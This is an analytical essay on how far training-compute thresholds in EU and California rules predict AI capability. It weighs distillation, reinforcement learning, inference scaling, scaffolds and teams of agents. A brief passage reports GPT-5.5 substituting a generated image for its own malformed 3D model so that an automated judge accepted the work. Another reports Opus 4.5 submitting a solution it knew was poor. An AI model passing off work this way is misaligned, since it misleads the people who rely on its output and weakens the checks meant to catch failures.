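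If savings grow with scale, a threshold at 10^26 FLOP goes out of date faster than one at 10^23, and developers with little compute benefit less than the average rate suggests. But the evidence comes from tiny models. The lowest rate in the table is based on experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP, with the result extrapolated to 10^23.

"Algorithmic" is also a doubtful label for this progress. Epoch AI points out that tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Better data could explain much of the gap. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect, apart from the switch to reinforcement learning and some changes in the later stages of training, and that better data has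 had a much larger effect than most of them.

The distinction has some practical use for a compute threshold, because the EU's official total includes the compute used to generate private training text, while hiring experts to write problems adds nothing to it.

The sixfold figure may also be out of date, because its data end in 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Capability scores haven't accelerated as much, so multiplying the sixfold figure by seven wouldn't be justified.

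### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation can cut the training compute a model needs very sharply. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the parent's training compute, Epoch AI reports. Suppose a developer achieved the same ratio with a parent trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP:

0.03 × (2 × 10^26) = 6 × 10^24

The distilled model would fall below the European threshold, because the EU doesn't count the parent's training. DistilBERT was small and old, so its exact ratio may not hold for a frontier model. Still, the saving in compute can add to the sixfold trend, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data. A threshold can still cover the developer that trains the parent, but it is much less useful against a second company that trains its own model on the parent's answers.

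Reinforcement learning adds capability after pretraining. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On it, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although all three have almost the same pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, and score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 after pretraining, but scores 137.

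Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested the publicly available versions of OpenAI's. That difference can't explain the gaps among OpenAI's models, and Ho and colleagues rank the same four models in the same order: GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51.

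Their formula also gives a rough idea of what the step from GPT-4o to o3 was worth. To gain 0.74 units from training compute alone, with no change of method, a developer would need

e^(0.74 / 0.168) ≈ 80 times as much.

Taken separately, the three Llama families give factors from 40 to nearly 500, all well above the 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler cited for post-training in 2024. Part of the improvement comes from extra inference rather than training, because o3 reasons at length before it answers. Even so, it is hard to see how two models so close after pretraining could end up this far apart unless reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

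Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup began around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

California and the EU give an operation in reinforcement learning the same weight as one in pretraining. Counting reinforcement learning this way may not help much, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models still used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the company's disclosure.

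### Where compute still predicts capability

Training compute is still informative about capability. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the history of the field as dominated by scale, with more compute, power and data consistently improving performance. Ho and colleagues plotted their capability scores against training compute and found that each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same amount to the score, a relationship they hadn't built into the scores.

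That plot somewhat overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a line through all of them attributes the gains from both to compute. Comparing models within a family avoids this problem. Among Llama models of the same generation, ten times the training compute added between 0.3 and 0.5 units of capability. A year of better methods at constant compute adds about 0.3. So for two models trained with the same methods, a tenfold difference in compute equals about fifteen months of progress in methods, and a regulator who sorts such models into classes by factors of ten in compute will usually get the order right.

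Compute is less reliable for ranking models from different companies. The ten best models in the same data are within about 0.2 units of each other, a gap that a little over three times the compute would close. A modest advantage in data or reinforcement learning is enough to reorder them. This weakens Erben and colleagues' plan to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Compute should still separate those models from ones trained with a hundredth as much, unless the smaller models are distilled.

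A fixed training-compute threshold is least reliable for comparing models released in different years. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does substantially better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU than GPT-3 from 2020, although both had the same training compute. A threshold based on GPT-3 would have put both models in the same category.

Kaplan considers a training-compute total a poor guide to capability but calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are compatible because developers need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a company that has used it well can then train a frontier model in a comparatively small final run. The legal totals exclude the experiments through which the company learned how to train that model.

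## How much capability can extra inference buy?

On most tasks, extra inference can make up for roughly a tenfold shortfall in training compute. It may make up for a thousandfold shortfall when a computer can check each answer with little computation, but it helps very little on questions that only test knowledge. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP can therefore match some models above the European threshold on some tasks, but seldom on all of them.

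### Longer reasoning and repeated tries

The simplest way to use more inference is to let the model reason at greater length before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can work in steps and correct earlier mistakes. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learn to do this during reinforcement learning. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning raised scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as using ten times the training compute would have. However, a model that starts with a wrong approach tends to continue with it.

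Another way is to run the model many times on the same question. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 tries (1 − 0.98^100). It needs 35 tries to reach 50%.

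But somebody still has to find the right answer among the hundred. Picking one at random works 2% of the time, the same as a single try. A perfect check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, recovers the full 87%, but most checks are worse. Suppose one accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Each try then has a 2% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 0.98% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so the first answer to pass is right only 67% of the time. For a harder problem, with p at 0.1%, that falls to 9%. More sampling raises the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right.

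Voting selects the most common answer without checking whether it is correct. If a model is right 30% of the time, voting selects the right answer as long as the wrong answers are scattered. But if the model makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, voting selects that mistake, and adding more votes makes this more certain. Voting also doesn't work for computer programs, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

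In a note on measuring agents, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites experiments by Bradley Brown and colleagues. As they increased the number of samples over four orders of magnitude, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing. But when voting or a learned scoring model was used to choose an answer, performance levelled off after several hundred samples.

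The formula also wrongly assumes that p is the same for every problem. METR quotes another paper as saying that AlphaCode, a program-writing model, solved almost none of its test problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If the problems had all been equally hard, 15% at 1,000 tries would mean a p of about 0.00016, and a million tries would have solved practically all of them. But p was very small for many problems and perhaps zero for some.

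A good checker can also guide a search by scoring partial solutions, so that the software can drop the poor ones and use the remaining compute to extend the rest. In DeepMind's Go programs, for example, a neural network proposed moves and the software followed the most promising lines many moves ahead.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift to inference would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. His rule of thumb was:

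effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, this rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model, trained with a tenth of the compute set by the European threshold, would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, about six times California's threshold.

No company could afford 10,000 times the inference for every customer, but for a handful of tasks it costs very little. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token when it runs. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP, and 10,000 such answers take 1.6 × 10^18, which a single A100 chip at peak speed could do in about an hour and a half. So small a model might not gain much from the extra tries, but a lack of compute wouldn't prevent anyone from trying. Ord worries in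 particular about people who need only a few very good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons.

He also explains why regulators can't simply add deployment compute to the threshold. The existing rules try to identify dangerous objects, but a threshold that included inference would depend on what each user does with the object, which the developer can't know in advance.

By October 2025, Ord had softened "derail" to "complicate" in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). He stressed that the most capable models would probably still be those with the most training compute, because they benefit from extra inference too. He also noted that current methods often reach a plateau where more compute stops helping, although companies keep pushing that point back. For example, OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. One fix he considered was a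 second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference, though he conceded that this would blur a clear line.

The other half of his argument concerns inference during training. A developer can run a model with a great deal of inference, train a new model to give the same answers without it, and then repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself using search, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network still played at 3,055, because training had built the results of that inference into its parameters.

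Ord says it is not at all clear that this would work for language models. Go has an exact rule for who has won, and most language-model tasks have no comparable rule. If it did work, the EU's total would include the inference used to generate private training data. But read literally, the exception for distillation might allow a developer who trained a fresh model in each round to count only that round's compute.

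Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a loop and found only circumstantial evidence. Relative to the Chinchilla ratio, parameter counts are shrinking by about 40% a year, which makes it cheaper to generate data. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks is also falling, by a median factor of 73 a year. That estimate is uncertain, because other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000.

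### Ruiloba Portilla's test of the trade

There are better data for inference at deployment. Ruiloba Portilla took public test runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted each test's runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

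For models released in each half-year, scores rose with tokens and then flattened. In later periods, scores were higher and usually flattened at larger token budgets, but the steepness of the rise did not change consistently. When Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute, those with more scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that top performance needs both training and inference compute, and that training-compute thresholds remain usable.

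The exchange rate comes from GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training. The arithmetic doesn't support that:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log10(14.4) ≈ 1.2

A rate of 1.4 orders would mean 25 times as many tokens, or about 2.8 million.

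Another problem is that each point on the study's curves averages the ten models that did best in that budget band, rather than following a single model as its budget grows. The models that use many tokens may therefore also differ from the others in age and training method, and a plateau could simply mean that the models that use the most tokens happen to be mediocre. The training figures for most closed models are also estimates, and the study leaves out repeated sampling, the method with the greatest potential on tasks that a computer can check.

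A comparison of two OpenAI models avoids most of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train (4.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 5.5 × 10^23). Both are below the European threshold. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks, which suggests that a model has to be good enough to make progress on a problem before more reasoning helps much.

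### Tokens are not operations

Both the 1.4 and the corrected 1.2 count tokens, and a token costs fewer operations on a smaller model. Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, with 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters. With the 2N rule, they use

2 × (3.6 × 10^9) = 7.2 × 10^9 FLOP per token

2 × (5.1 × 10^9) = 1.0 × 10^10 FLOP per token

so the larger model costs 1.4 times as much per token. If the GPQA ratio applied to such a pair, the smaller model would need 14.4 / 1.4, or about 10 times the inference compute. For dense models trained in Chinchilla proportions the difference is bigger, because the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A model with ten times the training then has 3.2 times the parameters, and the smaller model needs only 14.4 / 3.2, or 4.5 times the operations.

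Reducing training compute by one order of magnitude would therefore require between 0.7 and 1.0 orders of magnitude more inference compute, considerably less than the published 1.4. The 0.7 and 1.0 figures are both somewhat too low, because the 2N rule leaves out the extra computation that long text requires, and the smaller model has more text to process. Even so, the corrected range implies that inference is a better substitute for training than Ruiloba Portilla's summary suggests.

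### Tests at rising budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested long tasks in which an agent uses tools, which neither half of that study covers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the software showed them whether each answer was right.

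| Benchmark | Kind of task | Token budget, usual and raised | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |

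The rows aren't directly comparable, because evaluators already test software engineering with generous budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% over the same range, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

HealthBench scores barely changed when inference increased more than 600-fold. But ten short runs produced at least one above-median answer in 78% of cases, compared with 50% for a single long run with the same total budget. The model could often produce a good answer, but a doctor would have had to pick it out. Feedback also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether they were right and 9 points when they didn't. Even the 9-point gain comes from generous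 scoring, which gave credit if any submitted answer was correct.

On hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In an earlier AISI study of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get this gain. Switching to a newer model improved results much more. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

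Extra inference seems to help more with attack than with defence. *Beyond Success Rate* found that a larger budget helped agents on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they could explore for longer and recover from mistakes. A larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, which tests the work of a security operations centre.

AISI also expresses its results as time horizons, defined here as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Some of that increase is to be expected. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks take more compute, just as they take a person more hours. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion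 to the time a skilled human would take, so an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens may fail at a long task merely because it runs out.

To judge whether a small model can catch up, we therefore have to compare models at the same budgets, and the evidence favours the stronger ones. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so the gap between them widens. One recent model went from 40 minutes to 4 hours. This counts against the idea that a weak model can catch up on long tasks just by running for longer. It doesn't directly prove that larger training runs bring greater gains at high budgets, because newer models don't always use more training compute, as Anthropic's disclosure showed.

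METR's data on software tasks support the same conclusion. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calculates that GPT-5's time horizon grew from about 30 seconds to 3.5 hours as the spending limit rose, then levelled off. Across successive models, time horizons at 50% reliability doubled about every three months even with spending capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost, and the trend was nearly the same without a cap. So most of the progress between models came from better models, and rather little from spending more on each task relative to its human cost.

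Ord had read METR's earlier chart as moderate evidence that agents' hourly cost was rising exponentially. According to the LessWrong analysis, he inflated the hourly figure by dividing the budget needed for the longest tasks by the length of a much shorter typical task. That objection seems right to me on costs, but returns flatten on either account. In Ord's reading of the chart, every agent's performance eventually plateaus, while human output keeps growing with pay.

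### A small model that caught up

The clearest case of a small model matching larger ones comes from mathematics. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model first writes 16 solutions to a problem. The software then draws four at random, shows them to the model and asks for a better one. It repeats this step 16 times to get a new set of solutions. After ten rounds, it picks one solution at random. The method uses no outside checker, and the model never explicitly scores the solutions.

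| Method | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | SuperGPQA (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Repeated self-correction | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 48.2% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

With this method, Qwen3-4B performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini at its high setting, both much larger reasoning models. A dense model with 4 billion parameters would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only after training on over 400 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Qwen3-4B is therefore surely far below the threshold.

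The method used around 160 solutions for every question. AIME has only 30 questions, so the 29-point gain amounts to about nine of them. On the knowledge test, where more reasoning can't supply a missing fact, the gain was under six points and plain voting did slightly better. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the method's accuracy approaches, but does not exceed, the share of problems for which at least one candidate solution is right. The method is good at finding and spreading correct reasoning that the model already produces occasionally.

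A little training changes how much a model gains from combining solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse at this on four of five tests, but when Venkatraman and colleagues trained it to combine solutions, it beat the original model on four of the five. This supports Ord's idea of treating models differently if their post-training prepares them for heavy inference, although a regulator would have trouble defining which post-training counts.

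### How far below a threshold can a model start?

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra inference compute is needed to replace training compute in different kinds of task. It fitted curves to results from several techniques, including search in the board game Hex and AlphaCode's repeated sampling of programs. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, extra sampling replaced about one order of magnitude of training compute but required 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. With unlimited submissions, it replaced up to four orders of magnitude of training compute and required six more of inference compute. The table applies the paper's ranges, adjusted where later evidence calls for it, to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

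| Type of task | Training shortfall that inference can cover | Extra inference needed | Starting point to match a 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Very little | More barely helps | Close to 10^25 |
| General questions with no cheap check | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times | 10^24 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times | 10^23 |
| Cheap automatic check and unlimited tries | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^21 to 10^22 |
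| Long tasks for agents | Unmeasured, probably under 10 times | Unknown | Probably above 10^24 |

The estimate for general questions is the best supported, because Ruiloba Portilla found much the same exchange rate with newer models and different data. The estimate for unlimited tries is the weakest. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated it over twice the range of their data and say they have low confidence in it, and a mathematics model they examined levelled off even with unlimited tries. They had seen trades this large only in programming and formal proofs, but they name hacking and chip design as other tasks where answers might be easy to check, which makes the estimate important for regulators. The last row is my own guess, based on the AISI results and the gpt-oss comparison.

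All these estimates may be too high for current models. In 2023 a typical model answered without much reasoning, so there was a lot to gain from extra inference. Reasoning models now get part of that gain by default. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less from parallel attempts, and that on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long run of the same total length.

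At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, better training methods would also make up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute in about fifteen months, and may then make up for another factor of ten. Extra inference, by contrast, can replace training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ord himself wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that he expected inference scaling to start slowing soon.

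The choice between more inference and more training depends on how many answers a developer needs. Suppose the GPQA ratio held for the two gpt-oss models, and the larger one needed 2,000 tokens for an answer that took the smaller one 28,800. The smaller model would use about 1.9 × 10^14 more FLOP per answer, but training it took 4.4 × 10^24 fewer. Its total compute would stay lower for the first 23 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number within months and would do better to train the larger model. A group that wants a few thousand answers to hard questions would do better with the smaller model, and could stay below the training threshold with very little extra inference compute.

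## How much do tools, scaffolds and teams of agents add?

On suitable tasks, giving a model a tool can improve it as much as training it with twenty times the compute. Elaborate scaffolds and teams of agents add less than their popularity suggests. Given the same number of tokens, they have often failed to beat a single agent in a simple loop, except on work that splits into independent parts. Switching to a better model has usually made a larger difference.

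### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term "non-model gain" for any improvement that doesn't come from pretraining or standard post-training. They divide these gains into three kinds:

- inference gain, from using more compute when the model runs;
- systems gain, from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts or fine-tuning for a narrow use;
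- asset gain, from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

Compute thresholds capture some non-model gains. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning, and so does the EU when the model's own provider does the fine-tuning. The first two kinds of gain also overlap, since a scaffold that retries failed steps uses more inference. To measure the scaffold's own contribution, an experimenter has to hold the number of tokens constant.

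Goemans and colleagues, nine of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that developers can't foresee every system that others will build on their models. Only a few of these systems extend what a model can do. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Several outside teams have since built systems for similar work.

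Before release, a developer can test only a limited number of scaffolds, because each test takes engineering time and inference compute. After release, anyone with access to the model can try others, and a design that works is very easy to copy. Asset gain is even harder to anticipate, because a developer can't test its model with secret government data.

### What a retry is worth

A small calculation shows how a scaffold can help so much without changing the model. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. It succeeds with probability

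0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Now let the scaffold check every step and give the model one more try after a failure. If the check is perfect and the errors are independent, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time:

(1 − 0.0025)^20 ≈ 95%

The agent makes 21 attempts on average instead of 20, so it uses 5% more inference, not counting the checks. To do as well without retries, the model would have to lower its failure rate to one step in 400.

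Real checks miss errors, and a model that got something wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Let c be the share of errors the check catches and q the chance that a retry also fails. If the check never rejects good work, the success rate for each step is

0.95 + 0.05 × c × (1 − q)

| Scaffold | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 95% | 36% |
| One retry, perfect check, independent errors | 99.75% | 95% |
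| Check catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 79% |
| Perfect check, but half of retries repeat the failure | 97.5% | 60% |
| Both problems | 97% | 54% |

With both problems, the scaffold keeps less than a third of its ideal gain. The gain therefore depends heavily on how good the check is. A program's test suite can be very good at catching errors, but a second copy of the model may miss the same ones as the first.

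The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how badly an automated check can do on realistic work. The Center co-developed the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The Center also built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted didn't meet the professional standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own malformed 3D model. A judge could notice this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

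### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need for the same score. The gain is

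C′ / C

A gain of 10 means that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, but only on the benchmark tested.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the published results often gave them only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tool use was equivalent to using more than 20 times the compute.

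| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: web browser | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain of thought: prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
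| LATS: agent with search and memory | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the surveyed enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

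The case for tools was stronger than the case for scaffolds, because tools added almost no compute. LATS, the only scaffold in the survey with a measured gain, used about 80 times as much inference compute to match the effect of at least 10 times as much training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated that AlphaCode could make roughly the same trade just by sampling more programs. The LATS result therefore doesn't show that its coordination added anything beyond the effect of the extra inference.

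These figures are also old. Models now reason step by step without being prompted to, and developers often train them to use tools as well. Many of the enhancements the survey measured are now built into models through training, and the compute for that training counts towards the legal totals.

The survey doesn't establish that the asset gain from secret data is large, though it could be. Goemans and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. But in the survey, a carefully cleaned set of technical texts was worth a factor of more than 67 in mathematics and about 5 in other technical subjects. The mathematics figure exceeded 2,000 only when the model also voted over many solutions, which is an inference gain. The survey's one larger figure is for teaching a model to follow instructions, which is now a standard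 part of post-training.

### Same model, different scaffold

In February, METR (2026) tested whether the scaffolds that companies sell to programmers help a model perform better than plain ones do. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the basic agent loop. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and several more rate them. The software then carries out only the top-rated action.

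A METR researcher compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. The researcher measured the time horizon at 50% reliability.

| Model | Token budget | Scaffolds compared | Share of resampled results in which the commercial scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 million | Claude Code against ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | 16 million | Codex against Triframe | 14.5% |

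Claude Code did about as well as the bare loop, and Codex, if anything, did worse than Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant. The researcher quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to 32 million in case it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest some reasons. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who wasn't there, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its four-step plan to the end and submitted a solution it had realised was poor. Both products are mostly for programmers who check on the work, but nobody does that in METR's tasks.

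GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for that scaffold, might have done better, but the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Horizons have doubled about every three months across successive models, so even a doubling would equal only about three months of ordinary progress.

This contradicts a popular view among programmers. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, argues that much of the recent change in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It says METR missed this by never testing models in those tools, but METR had tested models in both. The post could still be right about interactive work, where a good scaffold may save the user time without letting the model complete longer tasks alone.

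METR's experiment shows that going from a simple scaffold to an elaborate one gains little. It doesn't measure the gain from having a scaffold at all, because a model can't do these tasks without one. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so an evaluator who tries only one scaffold may underestimate some models.

### One agent or several?

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, and this alone can make it look better. Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave both the same budget of reasoning tokens in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested five team designs, including debates and teams of specialists, on questions that require combining several facts.

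With 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and the debating team 37%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the debating team 38%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C and pass to each other. Then

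I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. The best possible guess from the messages is therefore never better than the best possible guess from the full context.

The theorem assumes a perfect reader, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts. Tran and Kiela accept that a team might do better in those conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that collect new information, such as by searching different websites, because their messages contain facts that weren't in C. This is one reason to expect more from tools than from discussion between copies of a model.

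Results are more mixed on tasks that use tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and compute. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On web browsing, a team whose members communicated directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower, by 39% to 70%. These figures are relative changes, not percentage points.

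Teams divide the token budget among their agents, so each has fewer tokens for its own work. They also spread mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while a coordinator that checked results before combining them kept this to 4.4-fold. Adding more agents doesn't solve these errors if the agents tend to fail in the same way. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, concludes that a hierarchy of agents approaches a point where more agents or layers add very little.

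Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb: extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's performance in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out weaknesses in this rule. The term of −0.236 is no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction. The check that seemed to confirm the rule in 15 of 16 cases used only 20 tasks per case. It also compared the single agent with the best of four teams, which favours the teams.

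They then tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with about 7,950 conversations and six models. Their team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. Under a limit on the tokens each system could write, the team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent's score and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

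A design fault probably explains part of that loss. The planning agent never saw the specifications of the database agent's tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of the planning agent's orders for changes exactly as written. However, the limit covered only the tokens the agents wrote. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, and a team has to read overlapping material several times. The team may therefore have used considerably more compute than the limit suggests.

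Much of what multi-agent products achieve therefore seems to come from using more compute at inference. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic itself attributes much of these systems' apparent advantage to the additional compute.

### Same setup, different model

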